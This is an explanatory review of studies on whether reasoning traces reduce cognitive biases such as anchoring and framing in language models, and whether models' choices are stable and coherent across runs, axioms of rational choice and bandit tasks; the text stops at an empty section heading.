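A model can calculate which gamble is worth more when the prompt states the odds, but many judgments can't be calculated this way. For example, a manager might ask for an estimate of how many customers will renew next year, and the prompt may contain details that shift the estimate without being evidence for it. The best-known example of this in people is anchoring, in which their estimates move towards an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. Another is framing, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses, or as survival rates or death rates.

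### Measuring a bias with paired prompts

Kraishan's score captures such effects without a known right answer. It compares a treatment prompt, which contains the suspect detail, with a control prompt, which does not, on a scale with n options:

s = k · (mean treatment − mean control) / (n − 1)

Suppose a model estimates the share of customers who will renew on an 11-option scale. Its average choice is 6.2 with the control prompt and 7.8 with the treatment prompt, which first asks whether the share is above or below 90 percent. People's estimates also rise after a high anchor, so k is +1 and s = (7.8 − 6.2)/10 = 0.16, a shift of 16 percent of the scale. For a low anchor k is −1, so a fall from 6.2 to 4.6 gives the same score.

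The method works only if the two prompts contain the same relevant information. If they don't, a model should answer them differently, but the score will count the difference as bias.

### The dual-process prediction

Many psychologists explain anchoring and framing with dual-process theory, in which a fast, associative process supplies a first answer and slower deliberation can correct it. If a reasoning trace works like deliberation, a model should show less bias when it writes one, and even less as the trace gets longer.

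Kraishan tested this prediction with 30 vignettes about managerial decisions, five for each of six biases. Seven models from four families (Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen) answered them in 12,350 calls. The amount of reasoning the models used varied much less than the requested ceilings. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three positive ceilings. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 1,600 tokens and the thinking version of Qwen3 about 1,400. At the lowest positive ceiling, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the limit in 79 percent of calls and Qwen3 in 52 percent.

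The reasoning models had higher average bias (|s|) than their standard counterparts in all four families, by between 0.015 and 0.056. The pooled difference was +0.031 (95 percent interval −0.010 to +0.074, p = .157). This is compatible with no difference or slightly more bias in the reasoning models, but a large reduction in bias is unlikely.

Longer reasoning traces did not reliably help either. Kraishan estimated how |s| changes with each doubling of the tokens used. The slope was indistinguishable from zero for Claude (+0.003, p = .372), R1 and Qwen3. It was +0.008 for GPT-5.1 (p = .018), but Kraishan points out that this model effectively had only two levels of thinking, none and a little.

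The same is largely true of Claude. Its three nonzero average trace lengths are within half a doubling of each other, so its slope mostly compares thinking with not thinking. R1 and Qwen3 always wrote a trace, and its average length hardly changed with the token ceiling. The experiment is therefore fairly informative about the effect of turning thinking on, but much less informative about the effect of lengthening it. No combination of model, setting and vignette averaged more than about 3,400 tokens, so much longer traces could still help.

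### Anchoring and the reversed biases

Results differed greatly among the six biases. The table shows each bias's average signed score across all models and settings, with p-values corrected for testing six biases.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Mean s | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move estimates towards an arbitrary number | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | Choose differently under gain and loss descriptions | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
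| Escalation of commitment | Keep investing in a failing project | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Confirmation | Favor evidence for an existing belief | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 |
| Availability | Overrate what comes easily to mind | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 |

Anchoring was the only bias in the same direction as in humans, and all seven models showed it. Framing, escalation, confirmation and loss aversion were in the opposite direction in all seven, but only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. In Claude and GPT-5.1, thinking moved the overall signed score slightly further from the human direction.

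All the models answered the same five vignettes per bias, so a quirk in those vignettes could shift every model's result in the same direction. Kraishan argues that randomly selected vignettes would not produce the same sign in every model, but five vignettes are too few to rule out a shared quirk.

Kraishan suggests that a risk-neutral chooser would produce the same loss-aversion result. If so, the control and treatment prompts must differ in something that matters to such a chooser, and the score is not measuring a bias. The loss-aversion vignettes account for roughly a third of the average |s| across the whole set, so a model that followed expected value more strictly could look more biased. This might explain some of the small difference between reasoning and standard models.

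Kraishan also tried a simple remedy for anchoring, telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The score fell on all five anchoring vignettes and in five of the seven models. The average fall was 0.015, about 9 percent of the anchoring effect (p = .057). Kraishan contrasts this with extra thinking, which had no reliable effect, but the restatement effect isn't established either.

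In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested other instructions on three standard models, using judgment tasks from the benchmark that Kraishan drew on. The instructions were meant to reduce bias, but they lowered the models' accuracy by 4.4 percent. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the control answer.

### Where reasoning models resist framing

In an earlier and much larger study, *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, using 220 scenario templates and more than 2.8 million responses. They measured resistance to a bias as the share of responses that do not show it. They conclude that reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resist framing better than other models of similar size, but show no comparable gain on other biases. The R1 models tested were smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's outputs.

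| Model | Type | Framing | Anchoring | Average of eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Standard | 0.365 | 0.703 | 0.663 |
| R1, Qwen 14B | Reasoning | 0.826 | 0.690 | 0.710 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Standard | 0.602 | 0.723 | 0.694 |
| R1, Qwen 32B | Reasoning | 0.865 | 0.728 | 0.780 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 0.818 | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 0.415 | 0.542 | 0.613 |
| R1, Llama 8B | Reasoning | 0.705 | 0.551 | 0.632 |
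| Llama-3.3-70B | Standard | 0.697 | 0.650 | 0.740 |
| R1, Llama 70B | Reasoning | 0.717 | 0.624 | 0.738 |

The gain on framing is large except in the biggest Llama model. Anchoring hardly changes except in QwQ-32B, which mostly matches Kraishan's results. A standard model can also score well without extended reasoning. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.821 over the eight biases, and the reasoning model o4-mini averaged 0.822.

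The two studies measure framing differently. To illustrate the bias, Knipper and colleagues describe a choice between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. The first surgeon succeeds 89 percent of the time and is the better choice, which a model can work out by subtraction in its trace. Kraishan's score instead counts any shift in a model's response between two descriptions, in either direction. A model that overcorrects for a frame would do well on Knipper and colleagues' measure and badly on Kraishan's, so the results don't contradict each other.

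Knipper and colleagues' scores also contain some measurement error. Their program inferred each model's choice from which options the response mentioned and how positive the nearby words were, so it could identify the wrong choice when a long response discussed every option.

### Preferences and beliefs

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it matters whether a question concerns preferences or beliefs. The study put 16 classic questions to twelve models, 100 times each. Six concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay. The other ten concern beliefs, such as whether a model neglects sample size or thinks tails is more likely after a run of heads. All twelve were standard models, so the study provides no direct evidence about reasoning traces.

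The most advanced models mostly gave rational answers to the belief questions and often gave human-like ones to the preference questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten belief questions and mostly human-like on five of the six preference questions. GPT-4 was mostly rational on eight belief questions and human-like on three preference questions. Compared with older models of similar scale, the advanced ones were 41 percentage points more likely to answer belief questions rationally and 23 points less likely to answer preference questions rationally.

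Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computation improve beliefs. The trend in preferences may not have lasted, since Mikaelson and colleagues found that later GPT models moved closer to risk neutrality.

One of the preference questions shows why calculation cannot remove every framing effect. In the first scenario, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining another $1,000. In the second, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios offer a choice between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first scenario and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama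 3 70B took the sure option in both scenarios in every run. All four options have an expected value of $1,500, so calculating expected value correctly gives a model no reason to prefer one option, and the framing can still determine its choice.

One of the belief questions tested anchoring, and its results varied more than Kraishan's. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never followed the anchor, Claude 3 Opus followed it in 57 percent of runs, and Llama 3 70B always did. The question comes from a famous 1974 experiment, so some models may have learned about it in training, while Kraishan's managerial vignettes are less well known.

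Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases. Telling a model to act as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, with a request to write out the steps, did not raise the share further on three questions about prospect theory. This result may be weak evidence about reasoning before a decision, because the answer template put the choice before the explanation. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with advice to avoid the mistakes it describes, cut the share of rational answers by 29 points.

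### Anchoring in negotiation

Negotiation provides the clearest evidence that reasoning can weaken an anchor. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models bargain over items from an online marketplace, and in one condition told the seller to open above its target price. They scored buyers by utility, which is 1 at the buyer's target price and 0 at the highest price the buyer should accept. When GPT-4o played both sides, the tactic lowered the buyer's utility from −0.04 to −0.41. Warning the buyer about the tactic raised it only to −0.35.

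Takenami and colleagues then kept the seller fixed and changed the buyer. The reasoning models o1 and QwQ-32B lost less to the tactic than the standard models did. The study did not switch thinking on and off in one model, so part of the difference may come from training. Reasoning also has a concrete use in this task, because each buyer knows its target price and can compare every offer with it. Unlike an arbitrary number, an opening price can reveal something about what the seller will accept.

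### Anchoring in emergency triage

In an emergency department, a nurse hears the patient's main complaint first, then asks about symptoms and history, measures vital signs, and assigns an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models update their rating as the conversation unfolds. They gave six models growing portions of 425 simulated conversations based on hospital records, with thinking switched off and on. The table shows agreement with the correct level, where a score of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and larger errors count more.

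| Model | Opening, thinking off | Opening, thinking on | Full conversation, thinking off | Full conversation, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.392 | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.289 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.316 | 0.366 | 0.332 | 0.309 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.473 | 0.424 | 0.457 | 0.393 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.385 | 0.186 | 0.339 | 0.244 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.461 | 0.314 | 0.391 | 0.321 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.448 | 0.380 | 0.347 | 0.316 |

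With thinking off, five of the six models did slightly worse after the full conversation than after its first four turns. After the full conversation, all six models agreed less with the correct level with thinking on than with it off, although most of these differences are within the margin of error. With thinking on, only the smallest Gemma model did noticeably better after the full conversation than after the first four turns, and it started from a very low score.

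The later turns did contain useful evidence. In 50 of the conversations, Srirag and colleagues let three clinicians and the models decide when they had heard enough. The clinicians waited longer and reached agreement of 0.89 to 0.94, while the best model reached 0.295. In the four open models, the probability of the correct level fell by a factor of two to six as the conversation went on.

It is less clear whether this is anchoring in the usual sense. The main complaint, unlike an arbitrary number, is relevant information, so the failure is giving too little weight to what follows. Its position also seems to matter little. When the researchers moved the opening turns to the end, agreement after the full conversation returned to about its normal level. Even deleting those turns lowered final agreement by only 0.01 to 0.09. The models may instead be poor at using vital signs and history, wherever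 these appear. The researchers ran both tests only with thinking off, so the results can't show whether a reasoning trace changes how much a model relies on the complaint.

Early errors also persisted in a study of blood-cancer cases, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026), in which 32 models requested test results over three rounds. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 65.6 percent were still not fully right in the last round. This was partly because later rounds demanded more specific diagnoses, and about half of the initially correct diagnoses also fell short by the end. Even so, 91 percent of the rated reasoning traces passed a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. The study did not compare results with and without thinking.

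### How near-rational gambling and anchoring can coexist

The reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study chose gambles almost exactly by expected value, and their choices reversed consistently when gains became losses. The reasoning models in Kraishan's study, two of which Ge and colleagues also tested, still followed anchors. This is probably because the odds and payoffs of a gamble determine its expected value, so once the model has written that number down, an irrelevant detail can have little effect on its choice. The task about surgeons in Knipper and colleagues' study is similar. An estimate of next year's renewals can't be calculated this way, so the model has to weigh loosely related considerations. The anchor may enter the reasoning trace as one of them, or as the starting point for the rest.

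This explanation is an inference that none of these studies tests directly. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) offers some support. It reports that reasoning models show only mild anchoring, and that their traces tend to mention the anchor less often on questions where its effect is mild. But this is a correlation, and a stronger anchor might cause more mentions without the mentions themselves increasing anchoring. Kraishan's restatement result is evidence against the explanation, because if the anchor's presence in the text were the problem, an instruction that puts it there should have increased anchoring. The effect may depend on whether the model treats the number as evidence or merely repeats it.

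Researchers could test this explanation directly by putting the same irrelevant number before a question with a computable answer and before one that calls for an estimate, then running the same model on both with thinking on and off. If the explanation is right, thinking should remove most of the anchor's effect on the first question and much less of it on the second.

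## Whether choices are stable and coherent

Kraishan's bias score compares average answers, but most users act on a single answer. They also need to know whether the model would choose the same option if asked again, and whether its choices on related questions are consistent. A model can answer each question the same way every time and still contradict itself across questions.

### Agreement between runs

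Suppose a fraction q of runs on the same prompt end in option A and the rest in option B. Two independent runs agree if both give A or both give B, which happens with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

For q = 0.9, this gives the 82 percent mentioned earlier. At q = 0.6, the runs agree only 52 percent of the time, barely more often than two coin flips would, even though over many runs the model chooses A clearly more often.

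Psychologists call this kind of agreement test-retest reliability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes it from agreement across prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. It also warns that researchers need to repeat their runs even at temperature zero, because small rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates can change an answer.

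Reasoning models vary between runs too. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), the scores of four reasoning models over 30 runs overlapped so much that comparing a single run of each could reverse their ranking. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations, ten times per condition. Depending on the question, the most common answer made up a median of 63 to 84 percent of the runs. This is well above chance, although the study's chance level of 20 percent on a five-point scale is too low. If ten answers were picked at random from five options, the most common one would make up about 38 percent of them on average.

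In Ge and colleagues' study, reasoning models chose much less randomly than standard ones, so extended reasoning probably makes a model's repeated choices agree more often when gambles have stated odds.

### What a majority vote does to a bias

A user can also increase agreement by running the model several times and taking the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. If a single run picks A with probability 0.6, a majority of five runs picks A with probability 0.68, and a majority of 51 runs does so with probability about 0.93. If a single run picks A with probability 0.9, a majority of five runs picks A with probability 0.99.

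Majority voting strengthens whatever produced the majority, including a bias. Suppose a model picks A in 60 percent of runs only because the prompt lists it first. A vote over 51 runs would then choose A 93 percent of the time. It would be better to list A first in half the runs. A would then get 60 percent of the votes in those runs and 40 percent in the others, and the near-tie overall would show that the model has no real preference.

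Voting can also reinforce plain errors. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two small standard models. Compared with a single answer, a vote over all 64 lowered the chance of being right on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose by three to four points, because accuracy improved a lot on a few questions. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, since the majority was right only 28.6 percent of the time on the questions where Llama's answers agreed most.

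Thinking makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, eight times per question, on five benchmarks. For each question, the study measured how often two wrong answers match:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a. If five answers are wrong and four of them are identical, C is 12/20, or 0.6. On the science questions that Bahuguna used, turning thinking on raised the smaller model's average C from 0.65 to 0.77. C rose in all ten combinations of benchmark and model size. It also rose on the questions that both settings failed at least twice, in all nine combinations that had enough of them, which suggests that the increase isn't just due to the thinking model failing on different, harder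 questions.

Voting is therefore less likely to correct a thinking model when the model is wrong. There is also less to correct, because the share of questions answered correctly less than half the time fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On the main mathematics benchmark, voting recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy for both reasoning and standard models.

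The experiment used questions with right answers, and no one has repeated it with preferences. If the pattern also holds for preferences, a reasoning model will repeat a poor choice more often than a standard model would, and a user who takes agreement between its answers as a sign of quality will be more easily misled.

### Four axioms of rational choice

Coherence is consistency between choices on different but related questions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. In the axioms, L, M and N are gambles, and L ≽ M means L is at least as good as M.

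- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. A person may be indifferent but can't find two options incomparable.
- **Transitivity:** if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- **Continuity:** if L is better than M and M is better than N, there is a probability α between 0 and 1 at which M is exactly as good as getting L with probability α and N otherwise.
- **Independence:** L ≽ M if and only if the same holds after mixing both with a third gamble, so that αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N.

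Intransitive preferences can cost money. Someone who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap to a preferred option, and after three swaps will have the option they started with.

People often break independence. In the earlier example, most prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. Mixing each option with a 75 percent chance of nothing leaves a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000. Independence requires people who preferred the certain $3,000 to prefer the 25 percent chance of $3,000, but Kahneman and Tversky found in 1979 that most people switch to the chance of $4,000. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters predicts this switch, since the values of the new gambles under the theory are about 334 for the $3,000 gamble and 385 for the $4,000 gamble.

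Tak and colleagues tested language models on all four axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*:

- For completeness, they showed each pair of options in both orders. They counted a violation if the choice changed or the model declined to compare.
- For transitivity, they used triples of options, such as a lie that saves a life, a silence that lets someone die and a truth that does the same.
- For continuity, they offered $20 for certain against a gamble between $30 and $10. They raised the chance of the $30 from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five and checked that the model switched only once.
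- For independence, they checked whether mixing in a third gamble reversed a preference.

Tak and colleagues conclude that standard models often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that using them in economic settings therefore lacks a sound basis. Across several model families, models that wrote a reasoning trace met these requirements more often.

The tests support a narrower conclusion. The completeness score largely measures sensitivity to the order of the options. The prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so it could answer both by arithmetic. One independence question offered a 67 percent chance of $30 or the same chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who wants money would choose the first option without hesitation, whereas they might hesitate over the $3,000 question. The models also always produced their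 most probable token, so the scores don't show whether repeated runs would agree.

A reasoning trace can make an easy comparison harder. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30, its trace included the objection that an AI cannot receive money and concluded "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30.

Standard models can make transitive choices without a reasoning trace. In Buchanan and Foster's study, twelve models chose between portfolios by answering with a single token. Eleven ranked at least 95.7 percent of the scored triples consistently, and the twelfth, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so for 85.7 percent.

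Irrelevant details strongly affected the same models' choices. When the two portfolios were identical, most models put nearly all the probability on one label. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both changed the odds between the original two. For Gemma 4 31B, the average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15.

Buchanan and Foster averaged over both option orders before checking transitivity, so a model's preference for the option in one position could not lower its transitivity score. Tak and colleagues' completeness test counts such a preference as a violation. Part of the gain from thinking is therefore probably that option order influences choices less. Ge and colleagues also found this weaker influence when models chose between gambles.

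### What thinking leaves unchanged in economic choices

Tak and colleagues also estimated preferences, mainly for Qwen3-4B with thinking on. The model chose between a sure sum and a gamble whose expected value was 5 to 15 percent higher or lower. It switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble was worth more. Without thinking, the choices of the models they tested often barely depended on the difference in expected value.

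The function w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α) describes how a model weights probabilities, and it leaves every probability unchanged when α and β are both 1. With thinking on, the model's fitted curve was close to the straight line w(p) = p. The model also showed little loss aversion in coin flips between a gain and a loss of $5 to $14. Some standard models became more willing to accept such a bet as the possible loss grew, which suggests that they weren't processing the task at all.

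Other departures from expected value remained. One test offered $30 for drawing a red ball, either from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from one with 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most models nearly always chose the known urn, far more consistently than people do. This preference, called ambiguity aversion, isn't incoherent on its own, since a chooser who suspects that the second urn holds fewer red balls should avoid it. To show incoherence, researchers would also have to offer the prize for drawing a black ball. A chooser who preferred the known urn both times would be treating each color as less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, although the two chances must add up to 100%.

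The models' prices for everyday goods are harder to defend. People usually demand more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. All the tested models did the opposite. On average, Qwen3-4B would pay $7.89 for items such as a mug or a notebook but accept $5.17 to sell them. A trader could sell it an item and buy it back at these prices, earning $2.72 each time.

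Tak and colleagues suspected that the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted. So they told it that the item was a gift and that someone else wanted to buy it, but the selling price was still only $4.13. They suggest that training models to be helpful teaches them to quote fair prices instead of looking after their own interests.

### Induced emotions

The same study tested in two ways whether emotions shift these choices. In the first, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a frightened, angry or sad person. In the second, called steering, the researchers added a vector derived from texts that express the emotion to the model's internal activations.

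| | Emotional prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Typical trace | Reasons calmly about how an emotional person would choose | Takes on an emotional tone ("I'm shaking") |
| Fear and gambles | The model almost never gambles | It gambles less but still responds to expected value |
| Fear and possible losses | It rejects every bet | It demands a larger gain before accepting any loss |
| Sadness and the unknown urn | It avoids the urn slightly more, unlike people | It avoids the urn less, like people |

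Both methods slightly lowered compliance with the axioms, and stronger emotions lowered it more. Steering produced more human-like patterns, but its effects were smaller and less reliable.

Tak and colleagues found that thinking made the models respond more strongly to induced emotion. Without thinking, emotional steering often changed little beyond the style of the answer. One dilemma shows how emotion can affect a decision through the reasoning trace. The model could either save one life for certain or take a 25 percent chance of saving five lives and otherwise save three. The second option always saves more lives. When prompted to act frightened, Qwen3-4B correctly calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average, but then reasoned that a frightened person would prefer certainty and chose to save one.

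This isn't quite a failure of rationality, because the model was prompted to choose as a frightened person would and tried to do so. Standard models may also seem more resistant to emotion because their choices respond weakly to everything in these tasks, including the payoffs. Still, the result matters for anyone who deploys a reasoning model, because a user can change the decision by changing only the emotional tone of a prompt, and the trace will contain an argument for the new decision.

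### Inconsistencies that one ranking cannot explain

The transitivity axiom doesn't directly apply to a model that picks A over B in only 70 percent of runs. Researchers therefore use versions stated in probabilities. Let p_AB be the probability of choosing A over B, and suppose p_AB and p_BC are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity requires p_AC to be at least one half too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires more:

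p_AC ≥ max(p_AB, p_BC)

Suppose a model picks A over B in 70 percent of runs and B over C in 80 percent. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C in at least 80 percent. If it does so in 60 percent, its choices satisfy only the weak version. If it does so in 30 percent, its choices form a cycle, because it usually picks C over A. Taking the majority of five votes per question makes the cycle more consistent. The probabilities of picking A over B, B over C and C over A rise from 70, 80 and 70 percent to 84, 94 and 84 percent.

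Any chooser that gives each option a fixed score and adds the same kind of independent noise to every score satisfies the strong version. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether language models choose this way. Seven open models compared every pair within each of four sets: 50 jokes, 50 potential victims of a self-driving car, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings.

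The violations of transitivity were larger than a single noisy ranking would produce, even when the researchers held wording and order fixed. This was also true of the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. When choosing whom a car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model draws on several rankings, each of them coherent. A model that used the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often would pick A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, so its most frequent choices would form a cycle. Their statistical model allows up to five rankings per language model, and it usually predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, it assigned gpt-oss-20b the equivalent of 3.9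 rankings.

The inconsistency extends to facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, 41st in its main ranking but third in other rankings that together carried 41 percent of the weight.

A model with only one ranking can also violate the strong version if it is less certain about some options than about others, although this can't produce a full cycle like the one in gpt-oss-20b. The method found only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, yet the model's violations there still exceeded the noise.

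In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found less support for multiple rankings. Five models judged which of two moral violations was worse, for every pair among seven principles such as fairness and loyalty. The researchers read the probabilities from the first token, for 12 sets of vignettes per model. If choices come from a mixture of rankings, the probabilities for any three options must satisfy p_AB + p_BC − p_AC ≤ 1, where p_AB is the probability of choosing A over B. The two-thirds cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two-thirds of the time, just meets this condition. A cycle with 90 percent at each step gives 1.7, so no mixture of rankings can produce it.

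Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, while 36 fitted a single ranking in the weak sense. The model followed a single ranking with at least 90 percent probability on every pair in 8 sets. The two studies can both be right, because a mixture may predict choices better than a single ranking and still fail an exact test.

Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can make incoherent choices look coherent. Reversing the order of the vignettes changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet after averaging over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a neat ranking with physical harm as the worst violation. For three of those four, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. All five models ran without reasoning, so the study does not show whether reasoning would make their moral choices more coherent.

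### Which kinds of consistency improve

The best evidence that extended reasoning makes choices more stable and coherent is on sensitivity to option order and on choices that a model can make by calculating expected value. Evidence on other choices is thinner and mixed. Two of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested share a base, though the study did not switch thinking on and off. DeepSeek-R1 14B is a Qwen2.5 model trained on R1's outputs, and Qwen 2.5 14B is its standard counterpart. The table shows how far choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity on average, in percentage points beyond what one noisy ranking would produce.

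| Task | Qwen 2.5 14B (standard) | DeepSeek-R1 14B (reasoning) | gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | Olmo 3 7B Think (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Half-lives | 5.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| Jokes | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Moral dilemmas | 3.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 14B was more coherent than its standard counterpart on jokes and both factual tasks, but its shortfall in coherence on moral dilemmas was twice as large. This comparison is suggestive at most, because it rests on one pair of models with different training. Olmo 3 7B Think had the largest shortfall of all seven models on every task, so training a model to reason doesn't guarantee coherence.

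Reasoning does not clearly improve choices between money now and money later either. In Tak and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B with thinking on required less compensation for longer delays than for shorter ones, which makes little sense. The larger Qwen3-8B required more for longer delays, as one would expect, both with and without thinking. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reasoning trace made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

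The same study also tested whether models respect a deadline. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, when only the $20,000 could arrive before the deadline. A standard 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose the larger sum about half the time, depending on which option was listed first. Only frontier models, including o3, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose coherently in at least 95 percent of cases. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of extended reasoning from that of general ability.

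The results are probably mixed because, again, a model can settle a gamble by calculation but not a moral dilemma. It may focus on age in one trace and on social status in another, and argue consistently for a different victim in each. Thinking would then make each answer more internally coherent without making the answers agree with one another. Chawla and colleagues suggest analyzing the topics of the reasoning traces to check whether the separate rankings are real.

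## Learning from feedback, and tasks where thinking hurts

In the decision tasks so far, the model received all its information before choosing. Many choices also produce information. A company that orders from a new supplier learns how good that supplier is, but nothing about the others. Researchers study such situations with bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits").

### The bandit problem

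In a bandit problem, a chooser picks one of several options in each of T rounds. Each option has an average payoff that the chooser doesn't know, and the chooser usually sees only the payoff of the option it picked. The usual score is regret:

R(T) = Σ_t (μ* − μ(a_t))

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best option, and μ(a_t) is the average payoff of the option chosen in round t. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that regret counts every round, not just the final choice, because in practice people use the choices from the start. Keeping regret low requires both exploiting the option that looks best so far and exploring the others in case one is better.

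Suppose option A pays $1 in 50 percent of rounds and option B pays $1 in 70 percent. A chooser tries each once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, A pays on its first try and B does not, so the averages are $1 and $0. The chooser then never tries B again, because A's average will drift towards $0.50 but can never fall to $0. Over the remaining 98 rounds, this costs 98 × $0.20 = $19.60 on average. A few more tries of B would probably have corrected the mistake.

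Language models can behave much like this chooser. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), at the least random sampling settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched options after about 3 percent of losses and GPT-4.1 after about 9 percent.

There are two ways to explore. Random exploration means sometimes picking an option that doesn't look best, for no particular reason. Directed exploration means picking an option because little is known about it. A common model of choice separates the two:

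P(k) ∝ exp(β · [Q_k + φ · S_k + ρ · I_k])

Q_k is the estimated payoff of option k, S_k is the uncertainty of that estimate, and I_k is 1 if k was the previous choice and 0 otherwise. A low β means more random exploration, a high φ means more directed exploration, and a high ρ means a habit of repeating choices. Suppose one option has an estimate of 50 with uncertainty 2, and another has 48 with uncertainty 6. The first looks better when φ = 0, but the second looks better when φ = 1, by 54 to 52.

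### Thinking on and off in a two-option bandit

In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted this formula to models and people who had done the same tasks. In the first task, each of two options paid out around a fixed average for ten rounds. Three standard models either chose directly or followed an instruction to "think out loud" first. The researchers also switched thinking on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared low with high effort in o3-mini.

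Thinking generally increased directed exploration and made choices less random. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved towards the human level of directed exploration, and o3-mini exceeded it. This made little difference to payoffs over ten rounds, where regret differed between choosers by about as much as one wrong choice adds. When Zhang and colleagues extended the task to 300 rounds, the models with more advanced reasoning did about as well as a standard bandit algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty.

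A second analysis models exploration as noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/(n + 1)^α after an option has been tried n times. The best long-run rate is α = 0.5. Thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's α from 0.288 to 0.391, closer to the best rate. But o3-mini's α was above 0.5, meaning that it explored too little and settled too early on whichever option was ahead. This conflicts with the first analysis, in which o3-mini explored more purposefully than people. The conflict may arise because the second analysis has no separate term for uncertainty, but it's still a reason to be careful with both.

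### When the payoffs change

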